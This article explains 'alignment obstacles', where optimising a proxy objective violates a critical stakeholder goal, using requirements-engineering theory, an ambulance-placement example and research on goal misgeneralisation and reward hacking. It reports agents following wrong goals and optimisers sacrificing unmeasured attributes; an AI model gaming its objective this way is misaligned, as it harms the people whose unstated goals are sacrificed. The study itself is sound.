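# Alignment obstacles: when optimising a proxy objective violates critical stakeholder goals

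## Goals, objective functions and obstacles

An alignment obstacle is a situation in which a system does well on the mathematical objective its designers gave it and, by doing so, violates a goal that its stakeholders regard as critical. Stakeholders are the people who commission, build or use the system, and anyone else it affects. A goal is critical when they will not accept its violation in exchange for a better score elsewhere. The concept combines ideas from two fields that developed mostly separately. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system is for, contributes the idea of an obstacle, a condition that can occur in the world and that prevents a goal from being met when it does. Optimisation, the mathematics of choosing the best option by some measure, contributes the objective function, which may not match the goal.

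### Requirements and the world

Requirements engineers separate the machine they are building from the environment in which it will run. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) illustrates this separation with a lift. The customer wants the car to travel to a floor and stop there, but the controller can only set the motor's direction, switch the motor on and off, and read a sensor at each floor. Physical facts connect the motor and sensors to the car's movement. The car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds of the motor starting in the upward direction, the sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. The program therefore switches the motor off when the sensor comes on, and the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor.

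The requirement R is the condition that the customer wants to hold in the environment (the car stops at the floor). The specification S describes what the machine must do at its own interface (cut the motor when the sensor comes on). The domain assumptions D are statements about the environment that the engineers take to be true whatever the machine does (the car coasts 8 inches). The engineers have done their job when

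D, S ⊨ R

The symbol ⊨ stands for entailment, which means that R is true in every situation where D and S are true. Jackson, who writes E for the environment where others write D, adds that R must follow with no further knowledge of the environment. This is useful because everything the argument relies on must then appear in D, where people can check it. The statements must also be consistent with one another, as van Lamsweerde states in *From Worlds to Machines*, because contradictory premises entail anything.

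R and S are wishes, which stakeholders can negotiate or weaken. D consists of factual claims, such as how far a lift coasts, which can be wrong but cannot be negotiated. If the brakes wear and the car coasts ten inches, the program still satisfies S, but the car overshoots the floor and the requirement fails. This is why Zave, who wrote "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997) with Jackson, says of requirements that "the environment is not the most important thing--it is the only thing".

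D includes laws of nature, working hypotheses (in one of van Lamsweerde's examples, that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°) and expectations about people (such as that a driver who wants to set off will press the accelerator). It must also describe the environment as it will be once the machine is running, which may differ from today's. According to Jackson, a new system changes traffic patterns and human habits, for example, in ways that are very hard to predict.

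### Goal models

For any sizeable system, R is a large collection of statements at different levels, and engineers need a way to organise it. KAOS, a method that van Lamsweerde and colleagues have developed since the early 1990s, uses a goal model, which is a graph linking high-level goals to the lower-level ones that bring them about. Van Lamsweerde's *Requirements Engineering* (2008) defines a goal as a statement of intent that the system should satisfy through the cooperation of its agents, where "system" includes people and devices as well as software. An AND-refinement replaces a goal with a set of subgoals that together suffice for it. An OR-refinement offers alternative sets, any one of which would suffice.

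An automatic handbrake shows both. The top goal is that the brake releases exactly when the driver wants to start. There are several ways to get there: the driver presses a button, or speaks a command, or the car infers the wish from the engine. Each of these is an OR-branch. The third branch breaks down further, into three claims that must all hold: the brake releases exactly when engine speed rises, engine speed rises exactly when the driver presses the accelerator, and the driver presses the accelerator exactly when she wants to start. Every refinement carries an argument of the same form as Jackson's,

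{subgoals, domain properties} ⊨ parent goal

and engineers can chain such arguments from the bottom of the graph to the top. To move down the graph they ask how a goal could come about, and to move up they ask why anyone wants it.

Refinement stops when a single agent can take responsibility for a goal. If that agent is the software under construction, KAOS calls the goal a requirement (a narrower use of the word than Jackson's). If it is a person or an existing device, the goal is an expectation, which the software cannot enforce. The agent must be able to observe and control whatever the goal mentions. Jackson gives an example in which no agent can do this. A customer wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request when that passenger gets out early. An ordinary lift cannot detect which passenger pressed which button, so no program can meet this goal without a change to the lift.

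Goals also differ in how one tells whether the system has met them. A behavioural goal is either met or not met. Matulevičius and Heymans (2005), in *Analysis of KAOS Meta-model*, list four patterns of behavioural goal: a property must eventually hold (Achieve), eventually stop holding (Cease), always hold (Maintain) or never hold (Avoid). A soft goal, such as "Passengers should wait as little as possible", has no such clear-cut test, and stakeholders use it to compare designs by how well they serve it. This distinction differs from the familiar one between functions and qualities. Van Lamsweerde points out that most textbooks class keeping sensitive information secret as a quality, yet it is a behavioural goal because each disclosure plainly violates it.

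### Obstacles

First drafts of goals tend to be too ideal. Reviewers return their reports within four weeks, and everyone reads the email from the meeting scheduler. Van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000), made the search for what could go wrong a formal step of the method. Given a goal G and a set Dom of properties of the domain, a statement O is an obstacle to G when two conditions hold:

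1. {O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G (obstruction). If O occurs in this domain, G fails.
2. {O, Dom} ⊭ false (domain-consistency). O does not contradict the known properties of the domain, so it can occur.

The second condition excludes obstacles that cannot occur. Suppose an alarm must sound whenever a device is running with its pressure too low. This goal would fail if the alarm stayed silent at low pressure while the device was both running and starting up. But if the device can never be in both modes at once, this situation cannot occur, so it is not an obstacle.

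Under this definition, an obstacle can exist without any component breaking down. For example, a library's goal may be that every request for a book eventually succeeds. One obstacle is that a reader keeps requesting a book but never gets it, because each returned copy goes straight to somebody else. This can happen even if the staff and the software follow all their rules.

A more serious example concerns an aircraft's reverse thrust, which should be available whenever the plane is moving on the runway. Software cannot observe that directly, so the engineers refine the goal into an assumption (if the plane is moving on the runway, its wheels are turning) and a requirement on the software (if the wheels are turning, enable reverse thrust). The software can meet its requirement and the goal can still fail, because the assumption has three obstacles: the wheels are not out, something blocks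 them, or the plane is aquaplaning. In his later essay on Jackson's work, van Lamsweerde suggests that aquaplaning may have led to a serious incident in which an A320 landed at Warsaw on a rainy day.

How would the engineers know that three is all? Van Lamsweerde and Letier call a set of obstacles domain-complete when

{¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom} ⊨ G

that is, when the goal is sure to hold if none of them occurs. The runway list passes this test only if Dom also contains the statement that wheels which are out, unblocked and not aquaplaning do turn. Without that statement the same list is incomplete. Completeness is therefore relative to what the engineers know and have written down, and a proof of it offers no protection against a fact that nobody recorded.

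The handbrake has a slightly different obstacle. It uses engine speed as a proxy for the driver's wish to move off, but air conditioning also raises engine speed, so on a hot day the brake may release even though the driver has not touched the accelerator.

The older terms "hazard" and "threat" refer to obstacles to safety goals and security goals, respectively. A goal conflict arises when some condition in the domain makes several goals impossible to satisfy together. Van Lamsweerde and Letier treat an obstacle as the limiting case with only one goal. They returned to the subject in a retrospective, *Obstacle Analysis in Requirements Engineering* (2025).

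### Objective functions and proxies

Optimisation begins with a choice among options. The feasible set X contains every option open to the system once physical limits and rules have excluded the rest. The rules that do the excluding are constraints. An objective function f gives each option x in X a number, which may be a cost to keep low or a score to push high. Where low is good, an optimum is an option x\* in X such that

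f(x\*) ≤ f(x) for every x in X

The search for x\* ranks options only by f. Two options with the same value count as equal, even if they affect people very differently, and a very small difference in f is enough to decide between them. A stakeholder's goal is guaranteed to influence the outcome only if it appears as a constraint on X or as a term in f.

An objective function resembles a soft goal because it ranks options from better to worse. A behavioural goal is more like a constraint, since an option either meets it or is excluded from X. Making a behavioural goal one term of an objective function therefore turns it into a soft goal.

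The relation D, S ⊨ R still applies, but S takes a different form. In a conventional program, S states what the machine must do in each case. For an optimising system, the designers write something closer to "return the option in X with the lowest f". This specification is precise, and a good solver can satisfy it exactly. Whether it entails R, given D, depends on x\*, which the designers have usually not seen when they write f.

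In most practical cases f is a proxy objective, which stands in for goals it does not fully express. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023) uses the term "objective design" for translating a general goal, such as "drive safely", into exact mathematical terms. It gives the example of a self-driving car whose designers encode safety as always giving way, so the car may never make its turn at a busy intersection.

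In machine learning, designers shape behaviour through examples as well as formulas. According to *Alignment via Generalization* (2026), a learning proxy consists of a loss function (a formula that measures error, which training reduces) and the distribution of data on which training measures that error. Nobody knows how to write a loss function that fully captures good driving, so a natural substitute is to train the system to imitate human drivers. The choice of drivers and roads to record is then as much a part of the proxy as the formula. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) describes two layered approximations. The objective function approximates what people want, and its average over the training examples approximates its average over all the cases that could arise.

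Optimising a proxy that tracks the true objective well also optimises the true objective, and often no better formula is available, so using a proxy is not in itself a mistake. *Alignment via Generalization* calls any remaining gap between the proxy and the true objective the "alignment problem".

### Alignment as a requirements problem

Requirements engineers began to discuss this gap fairly late. In *Superintelligence Safety*, Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019) believed they were the first to point out that worries about very capable AI sounded like requirements problems. Their examples were King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine whose only task is to make paperclips and which converts the whole world into them. They read both as requirements that had not been stated precisely enough, and they distinguished ambiguity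 from incompleteness. Formal logic can reduce ambiguity to some extent, but somebody must still link the symbol for "paperclip" to actual paperclips, and that link leaves loopholes. They saw no general solution to incompleteness in their field at the time.

In the relation D, S ⊨ R, and in later versions that add soft goals and preferences, every goal belongs to a stakeholder. Kaindl and Ferdigg argued that an advanced AI system would also have goals of its own, might form new ones while running, and would need a theory that includes both sets of goals and the condition that they agree. They called for such a theory but did not supply it. An objective function is much simpler than the self-chosen goals they had in mind, but it already raises the same question, because the machine's target is separate from the stakeholders' goals and the standard method has no step that compares them.

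A year later, Kaindl and Ferdigg (2020), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for Superintelligence Safety*, contrasted superintelligence safety with existing safety practice. Standards such as ISO 26262, which covers cars, concentrate on functions that fail. A superintelligent system, they wrote, must create no hazards even if none of its functions fails. This paper and the earlier one are short position papers. The 2020 paper announces a plan to survey stakeholders by web questionnaire, but neither tries the approach on a working system. They establish that the question fits requirements engineering, but don't show that the field can answer it.

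*Opportunities and Challenges for GORE in the era of Learning-based AI* (Breaux, Guizzardi and colleagues, 2024) reports a panel discussion on goal-oriented requirements engineering (GORE) at a workshop in Pittsburgh in October 2024. The panel held that designers still need explicit goals when a system learns from data, because they use those goals to decide which features of the data matter. In a blind audition, for example, the goal of hiring good musicians makes the playing relevant and the player's gender irrelevant. Getting people to state their goals is harder. Someone who asks an AI system for a travel plan may never say that it should allow time to get from one stop to the next, and only discover the omission during the trip. The panelists did not settle whether a goal model should treat AI systems as tools or as agents on a par with people, which complicates a method that ends by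 assigning each goal to a responsible agent.

*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) makes the most direct use of obstacles so far. Its framework, REAL, interprets the failures of machine-learning systems as obstacles in terms of R, D and S. In its example of automated braking, bad weather is an obstacle because it undermines the assumption that the camera can see. Another obstacle is a pedestrian who appears too small to detect, even in conditions that the designers had accepted as normal. In both cases the system does its task badly, which makes these obstacles easier to notice than alignment obstacles, where the system does its task well.

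### An ambulance service

Ambulance dispatch is one of van Lamsweerde and Letier's main examples. Their goal is that within three minutes of a call, the service must mobilise a free vehicle that is no more than 11 minutes' drive from the scene, which allows at most 14 minutes from call to arrival.

A hypothetical ambulance service with the same limits covers a town, which accounts for 90% of its calls, and a rural area, which accounts for the other 10%. It has a fixed number of vehicles and is buying software to decide where they wait between calls. Its stakeholders include the managers who pay for the software, the dispatchers and crews who work with it, and the residents of both areas, most of whom will never hear of it. The critical goal is for an ambulance to reach every life-threatening call within 14 minutes.

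The broad goal at the top of the goal graph is that people who need an ambulance get one in time for it to help. Beneath it are two goals. The first is the critical goal, a behavioural Achieve goal that each life-threatening call either meets or violates. The second is a soft goal that the service respond quickly to calls in general.

The critical goal has an AND-refinement into four subgoals, each with its own agent:

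- The call-taker recognises a life-threatening call and records the right location.
- The dispatcher mobilises the nearest free vehicle within three minutes of the call.
- The crew drives straight to the scene.
- The placement software keeps a free vehicle within 11 minutes' drive of every place from which such a call could come.

The first three are expectations about people. The last is a requirement on the new software, and it has an OR-refinement because vehicles can wait at permanent stations or at roadside standby posts. Showing that the four together yield 14 minutes also requires domain assumptions, chiefly that the driving times on the service's map are right at all hours and that calls keep arriving in the same proportions as in the past. Some obvious obstacles are a flooded road, a caller who gives the wrong village, and two emergencies at once in a place with one vehicle.

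For the optimiser, an option x is a placement, a list of how many vehicles wait at each station or post. The feasible set X contains every placement that the fleet and the crews' shifts allow, and in this example at least one of them does keep a free vehicle within 11 minutes of everybody. The managers choose the mean response time as the objective, which the software must make as low as it can. Writing T(x) for the mean response time in town under placement x, and C(x) for the mean in the country, the objective function is

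f(x) = 0.9 · T(x) + 0.1 · C(x)

Mean response time looks like a sensible objective because the service already records response times, the public understands an average, and lowering it directly serves the soft goal. The 14-minute limit does not appear in the formula or among the constraints on X, and the mean gives a life-threatening call the same weight as a sprained ankle.

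## What makes an obstacle an alignment obstacle

Suppose the ambulance software must choose between two placements. One keeps every vehicle in town. The other splits the fleet so that a free vehicle is always within 11 minutes' drive of everybody, which keeps every response within 14 minutes.

| Placement | Mean in town | Mean in the country | Overall mean | 14-minute goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
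| All vehicles in town | 5 min | 30 min | 7.5 min | violated |
| Fleet split | 8 min | 12 min | 8.4 min | met |

The objective function f gives an overall mean of 0.9 · 5 + 0.1 · 30 = 7.5 for the all-in-town placement and 0.9 · 8 + 0.1 · 12 = 8.4 for the other. The software minimises f, so it returns the all-in-town placement, and a farmer with a heart attack waits about half an hour. The solver has no bug, and the map and call records are accurate.

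In every hundred calls, keeping the fleet in town saves three minutes on each of 90 town calls and adds 18 minutes to each of 10 rural ones. This saves 270 minutes and adds 180, so the average response is 0.9 minutes faster. The formula counts this as an improvement, although the managers called the 14-minute limit critical because they would refuse this kind of trade.

The outcome also depends on where the calls come from. If a share p of them is rural, the all-in-town mean is 5 + 25p and the split mean is 8 + 4p. The two are equal at p = 1/7. In a district where more than about 14% of calls are rural, the same software with the same objective would split the fleet and meet the goal, so a trial there would not have revealed the problem.

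### A working definition

The phrase "alignment obstacle" has no agreed formal definition, and its origin is unclear. The version used here combines the conditions for an obstacle from van Lamsweerde and Letier with a criterion for misspecified rewards from Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*. Let f be an objective function for which low values are good, X the feasible set, D the domain assumptions and G a critical goal. A condition O is an alignment obstacle to G when

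1. {O, D} ⊨ ¬G (obstruction): if O occurs in this domain, G fails.
2. O holds at an optimum x\* of f over X (optimality).
3. Some option x′ in X satisfies G (avoidability).

In the example, O is the condition that every free vehicle waits in town. Obstruction relies on two facts in D: life-threatening calls come from the country, and the drive there from town takes more than 14 minutes. Optimality holds because placing all free vehicles in town minimises f, and avoidability holds because the service could split the fleet.

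Van Lamsweerde and Letier's other condition, domain-consistency, does not need a separate clause in the definition. They show that it amounts to requiring that the obstacle occur in at least one possible scenario, and here the optimum is such a scenario.

O must also depend on what the system does. O rules out G, and x′ satisfies G, so O cannot hold under x′. A flood that closes every road would make the goal unachievable under any placement, so it is an obstacle but not an alignment obstacle.

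Ordinary obstacle analysis is mainly a search for exceptions, and van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend weighing each one by its likelihood and severity. An alignment obstacle, however, can be part of normal operation. For example, the all-in-town placement leaves the countryside uncovered at all hours, and a more reliable solver would produce that placement more often.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) uses a broader notion, misalignment, which applies whenever an AI system chooses its behaviour using a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. By that standard, the ambulance software is misaligned even in a district where it splits the fleet, because mean response time is never the only thing that affects a person's welfare. An alignment obstacle exists only where optimisation violates a critical goal, so engineers can look for one without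 first specifying everybody's true welfare, which nobody knows how to do. This narrower notion excludes harms that stakeholders dislike but would tolerate, such as a slower response to a broken wrist.

Misalignment is often compared to a conflict of interest. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* treats value alignment as a case of the principal-agent problem in economics, which can arise when one party acts on behalf of another. In one of its examples, a customer ordering groceries online wants them fresh, while the grocer wants to clear items that are about to expire. The grocer also knows more about the stock than the customer does. The ambulance software has no interest that competes with the managers', since they chose its objective themselves. But like the customer, the managers lacked information, because they chose the mean before they had seen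 which placement would minimise it.

### Every optimum or only some

Optimality requires O to hold at *an* optimum, and there may be several. Write X_G for the set of feasible options that satisfy G. The cost of the goal, in units of the objective, is

Δ = min f over X_G − min f over X

Δ is never negative, because X_G is part of X. When Δ is above zero, every optimum violates G, so any option that meets G has a worse score. In the ambulance example, Δ is 8.4 − 7.5 = 0.9 minutes if the split is the best placement that meets the 14-minute limit.

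When Δ is zero, at least one optimum satisfies the goal, but others may not. Suppose the software compares means rounded to the nearest minute. Both placements now score 8, and the software chooses between them based on an incidental detail, such as the order in which it lists them. The managers might run it for years without trouble until an update changes the order and moves every vehicle into town.

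This case belongs in the definition because, under the relation D, S ⊨ R, an optimiser's specification guarantees the goal only if the goal holds whichever optimum the software returns. Mechergui and Sreedharan apply the same test, counting a reward function as misspecified if at least one optimal way of behaving fails to meet the user's expectations. With a tie, a rule that prefers options satisfying G removes the obstacle without lowering the score, whereas with a positive Δ somebody has to agree to the loss.

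### Expectation Alignment

Mechergui and Sreedharan wrote their paper because they knew of no earlier work that clearly defined a misspecified objective. In their account, a user has an outcome in mind and chooses a reward function that the user believes will lead the agent to bring it about. The reward function is misspecified if the resulting behaviour does not meet the user's expectations.

Their setting is the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. It consists of a set of states, the actions open to the agent, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total discounted reward.

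An expectation is a limit on how often the agent visits certain states. It is written as a set of states, a relation such as = or ≥, and a number between 0 and 1. For example, "never enter state s" is ⟨{s}, =, 0⟩. The ambulance service's critical goal fits this form if s is the state in which a life-threatening call has waited more than 14 minutes.

The user holds beliefs about how the agent's world works (Dᴴ) and about which policies the agent might choose under a given reward. A reward is *human-sufficient* if every policy the user thinks the agent might choose would meet all the expectations in Dᴴ. Such a reward is *misspecified* if at least one optimal policy in the agent's actual domain (Dᴿ) breaks at least one expectation.

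This separates two kinds of mistake that look the same to an observer. A manager who believes that crews can reach the farms from town in ten minutes is wrong about the domain. If she knows the roads but assumes that spreading the vehicles out gives the lowest mean, she is wrong about the optimum. The ambulance managers were wrong about the optimum, so better maps would not have helped them.

The paper's main theorem concerns users who are wrong about the domain. If an agent faces two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and the user has them the wrong way round, any reward that looks right to the user will favour the unsafe switch. So there may be no reward function that the user would approve and that also works. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that it makes no sense to search for the user's one "true" reward, and that an agent should aim at the user's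 underlying expectations, which carry over from the domain as the user understands it to the actual one.

The example depends on the supervisor being unable to reward arrival in an end state. In the model, the agent earns reward for taking an action in a state, and it cannot act once it reaches an end state, so the reward has to go on the switches. If the supervisor could reward arrival in the safe state, a single formula would work whichever way the switches were wired. The example proves the theorem, which claims only that such situations can exist. It gives less reason to think they are common, since designers can often reward outcomes directly.

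Their definition differs from that of an alignment obstacle in three ways. First, it has no avoidability clause, so a reward counts as misspecified even when no policy could have met the expectation. They deal with this separately by saying that the agent should meet the expectations where it can and recognise when it cannot. Second, it treats all expectations equally, whereas an alignment obstacle concerns only critical goals. Third, the expectations are those of the person who writes the reward, who in the ambulance case is not the person waiting for the ambulance.

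### Incapacity, impossible goals and unspoken goals

A pedestrian detector that misses a child violates a critical goal, but usually not because it optimises its objective well. *From Failure to Alignment* reports such misses in its study of automated braking. A detector's loss function normally penalises missed pedestrians, so a version that detected the child would meet the goal and also score better. The miss is therefore a case of incapacity, because it does not satisfy the optimality clause.

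The same miss can have a different cause. Suppose a small network cannot be good at everything, and 1% of the pedestrians it meets are children. One version misses 1% of adults and 40% of children, which comes to about 1.4% of all pedestrians. Another misses 3% of each. If the objective is the overall miss rate and no other version does better, training favours the network that misses 40% of children. If the critical goal is to miss no more than one child in twenty, this is an alignment obstacle with the same structure as the ambulance example. The two causes call for different remedies, and engineers cannot tell which one applies from a single missed child on a test track. They have to find out whether a detector that met the goal would have scored better or worse on the objective.

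An unattainable goal fails the avoidability clause. If one farm lies 25 minutes from anywhere a vehicle could wait, every placement breaks the 14-minute goal, whatever the objective. Either the goal is too ideal or the budget is too small. This verdict can change, because people can change X. If the service rents a garage near the farm, some placement may meet the goal. If one does and the software still leaves the garage empty because that lowers the mean, the service has an alignment obstacle. Avoidability also means little if the only placements that satisfy one critical goal violate another. The stakeholders have to settle such a goal conflict among themselves.

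An unstated goal can still be critical, because people can be unwilling to trade it for a better score even if nobody has asked them. If only stated goals counted, designers could get rid of obstacles by not asking anyone. Claiming a goal afterwards is not enough, however, because any system could then be said to have an obstacle. The rural residents have never heard of the placement software, but there is little doubt what they would say if the managers showed them the table above. The obstacle exists before anyone voices the goal, although nobody can check for it until then. Many cases will be less clear, because people's answers depend on how and when someone asks them.

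People leave such goals unsaid for ordinary reasons. Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that people don't mention outcomes they believe impossible, such as a robot jumping onto the table. AI systems may then fail to fill in what the user left out. Breaux and colleagues report on a panel that linked this failure to the systems' weak common-sense reasoning at the time. *Alignment via Generalization* treats the problem as a question in learning theory, namely when a system that satisfies the requirements used in training will also satisfy requirements it has never encountered. It leaves open both the general answer and how to choose requirements that faithfully represent people's intentions. Until there is an answer, an analysis can rule out violations only of the goals it lists.

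### Goal misgeneralisation

In all the cases so far, designers could have found any fault in the objective by examining its formula. A learning system can also go wrong when the formula is right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it was not given. It gained reward for each correct visit and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that took a wrong order. The agent followed this bot too, even though it could observe its reward falling. It could still get around the obstacles, but its score finished well below zero, whereas an agent that did nothing would usually have scored 0 or 1.

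They call this goal misgeneralisation. It occurs when a system in a new setting has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits a different goal. A system that simply breaks down does not qualify. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, and they did not count this as goal misgeneralisation because the agent no longer behaved coherently. They identify goals from behaviour, so they need not claim that the agent represents "follow the bot" internally.

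Di Langosco and colleagues, whose work Shah and colleagues build on, give the best-known example. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the player crosses a hazardous level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had always earned the same reward in training, so the agent's experience didn't favour either goal.

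Neither case is an alignment obstacle under the working definition, because the intended behaviour would have earned more reward. The CoinRun agent misses reward when it passes the coin, and the sphere agent loses reward with each wrong visit. Both cases fail the optimality clause, as does the detector that cannot see the child, although these agents are competent at what they do.

The evidence on remedies supports distinguishing the two problems. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent gained a point for each apple it collected, lost one whenever a monster caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes experienced periods without monsters during training and did not develop this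 habit. Both groups had the same reward, and only their training experience differed. If the reward had been at fault, longer episodes would have trained the agents more thoroughly in the wrong behaviour.

However, the boundary depends on what counts as the objective. If the proxy includes the training data as well as the formula, the CoinRun agent does very well on its proxy, "reach the coin in levels where the coin is at the end", and the case becomes an alignment obstacle. The working definition therefore has to specify where f is measured, and it uses the conditions in which the goal must hold, which for a deployed system are the conditions of use. This is a convention, but it helps engineers tell whether the fault is in the formula or the training data.

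Researchers disagree about how serious goal misgeneralisation is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that it happens but argues that no known example comes close to the severity that arguments for catastrophe require, and that many examples involve very simple systems. It adds that any current language model can explain why it would be a mistake to collect keys and ignore the chests they open, an error that a game-playing agent might make. The known examples are indeed mild. Shah and colleagues, for instance, gave the 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher ten worked sums, each with two unknown quantities for it to ask about. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked the user what 6 was before answering. The argument about explanation is weaker, since a system can describe the right behaviour without behaving that way. The sphere agent continued its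 mistaken behaviour even when it received negative reward, which was direct evidence of its error.

### Systems that fall short of the optimum

The working definition refers to an optimum, which trained systems rarely, if ever, reach. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use the name "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" for the common belief that training produces a model that satisfies its objective. They argue that this belief is false in all realistic conditions. If they are right, a definition based on optima might seem not to apply to any real system.

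Their argument uses a standard decomposition from learning theory. The best conceivable model would have the lowest possible loss over every situation it might meet in use. A real model falls short of it for three reasons:

- Approximation error: a network of limited size cannot represent the best conceivable model, only the nearest thing within its range.
- Estimation error: training measures loss on a finite and often biased sample, and the model that does best on the sample need not do best in use.
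- Optimisation error: the training algorithm stops before it finds even the best model for the sample, often on purpose.

The excess loss is the sum of the three terms. The optimisation term can be negative, because stopping optimisation early can produce a model that does better in use than the exact minimiser on the sample would. Maier and colleagues' claim that none of the terms can be negative is therefore slightly too strong. The total cannot be negative, though, and in practice it is almost certainly positive. Maier and colleagues note that one misclassified image is enough to falsify the assumption.

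This also limits the argument as an objection to the definition. The assumption is so demanding that one wrong image can refute it, so its failure reveals little about how far a system is from the optimum. For an alignment obstacle, the size of the shortfall matters only relative to Δ, the smallest increase in f above the optimum that satisfying G requires. Let x̂ be what the system actually does. If its shortfall f(x̂) − f(x\*) is less than Δ, then f(x̂) is lower than f at every option that satisfies G, so x̂ violates the goal.

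In the ambulance example, any placement with a mean below 8.4 minutes breaks the 14-minute limit. A mediocre solver that returns a placement with a mean of 8.0 misses the optimum by half a minute and still leaves some rural patients waiting too long. If a solver misses the optimum by more than 0.9 minutes, the argument no longer applies. It may find a placement that meets the goal, or it may return one with a mean of 9 minutes that also leaves rural areas uncovered. In that last case the solver is at fault, because the split would have been better by both standards.

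The optimality clause can therefore be generalised to cover real systems by requiring that O holds under the system's actual behaviour x̂ and that no feasible option satisfying G has a better value of f than x̂. An exact optimum always passes this test if O holds there, so the earlier version is a special case. The general version also classifies the hard cases the same way. Neither failure qualifies, because a detector that detected the child would ordinarily have scored better, and so would an agent that picked up the coin.

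For a large learned model, the test can rule out an alignment obstacle more easily than it can confirm one. One alternative that meets the goal and scores better is enough to show that the problem lies in capability or training. Showing that no such alternative exists would require searching every behaviour the model could have learned, which is infeasible for a modern network. Engineers can compare the systems they have trained, but a verdict of "alignment obstacle" based on that comparison is provisional.

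Estimation error is a further difficulty because it changes the function that training minimises. Maier and colleagues describe an image model that learned to associate insects with the foliage behind them, and so could fail when an insect appeared against another background. Its score on the training sample did not reveal this. An analyst who measures f on that sample may find an excellent score alongside a violated goal, and wrongly blame the formula for a fault in the data. This is the practical reason for measuring f under the conditions of use.

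Those conditions can depend on the system. Maier and colleagues call this performativity, giving the example of a recommendation system whose suggestions change what its users do. Something similar could happen to the ambulance service. If country people learn that an ambulance takes half an hour, some will drive to hospital instead of calling. Suppose this cuts the rural share of calls from 10% to 5%. The all-in-town mean drops to 6.25 minutes and the split mean to 8.2, so Δ rises from 0.9 minutes to 1.95. The objective now favours the harmful placement by a wider margin because some of the people it harms no longer appear in the data. To catch this, D has to describe how callers respond to each placement, and last year's call records don't show that for a placement nobody has tried.

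## Goals left out of the objective

When nobody pursues a goal, how well it is met usually stays about the same. Suppose an ambulance service has always kept one vehicle in a village garage because a former manager lived nearby, so the village has some cover that nobody planned. Placement software that minimises the mean response time will move that vehicle to town if it saves more minutes there. Optimising an objective that omits a goal is therefore usually worse for that goal than not optimising at all, because the optimiser reallocates whatever the goal depended on.

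The ambulance managers' objective at least included rural response times. If they had measured only the mean response time in town, T(x), the software would have kept every vehicle in town, even in a district where most calls were rural.

The AI researcher Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, a system optimising it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a mathematical model to determine when this happens and when it does harm.

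### A model with missing attributes

The model describes the state of the world as a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L). Each number measures an attribute that people value, such as the diversity of the posts on a website. A human designer wants a good state but can change the world only through a robot, which stands for any AI agent. The model has four parts:

- True utility U(s) measures how good a state is for the human. It is continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute, so more of anything is better if the rest stays the same.
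- A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. The constraint function C is also continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute, so every attribute uses up some of a shared resource.
- Each attribute i has a lower bound b_i, below which it cannot fall.
- The human gives the robot a proxy utility function Ũ, which depends on only J of the attributes, with J < L.

High values of U and Ũ are good, unlike high values of the ambulance objective f. The robot starts in state s₀ and changes the world continuously, passing only through feasible states. In the long run, its proxy score reaches or approaches the highest feasible value, or grows without bound if there is no highest value. The model places no other restrictions on the robot's path, so the results hold for any optimisation algorithm.

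Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot's path settles on a state s\*, and Ũ is continuous and strictly increasing, then every omitted attribute is at its lower bound in s\*. If an omitted attribute were still above its bound, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase the score, so the optimisation could not have ended at s\*.

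As they point out, s\* may still be the best state available, because an attribute's lowest level can be harmless. For a critical goal, however, the result is often enough to establish an alignment obstacle. Suppose the goal requires an omitted attribute k to stay at or above some level g that is higher than b_k. The robot's path ends with k at b_k, so the final state violates the goal. If any feasible state keeps k at g or above, the failure was also avoidable.

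In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) build on an economic model of agents with several tasks. They claim to prove a related result from five axioms: any optimised AI agent puts too little effort into aspects of quality that its evaluation does not cover, whichever alignment method its developers use. This is weaker, since too little effort need not mean the lowest possible level.

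### An example with three attributes

Suppose an ambulance service divides a fixed amount of staff time between town cover (a), call handling (b) and crew rest (c). Zero stands for last year's level of each, and a negative number means that the service has cut below it. The service has six extra units to allocate, so a + b + c ≤ 6. True utility is

U = 3 − 2⁻ᵃ − 2⁻ᵇ − 2⁻ᶜ

Each unit added to an attribute increases utility by half as much as the one before, and each unit removed reduces utility by twice as much as the one before. The service keeps figures on town cover and call handling but not on rest, so the proxy is their sum, a + b. All six units start in rest. At each step, the optimiser moves two units out of rest, one to each of the other attributes.

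| Step | Town cover a | Call handling b | Crew rest c | Proxy a + b | True utility U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.94 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.25 |
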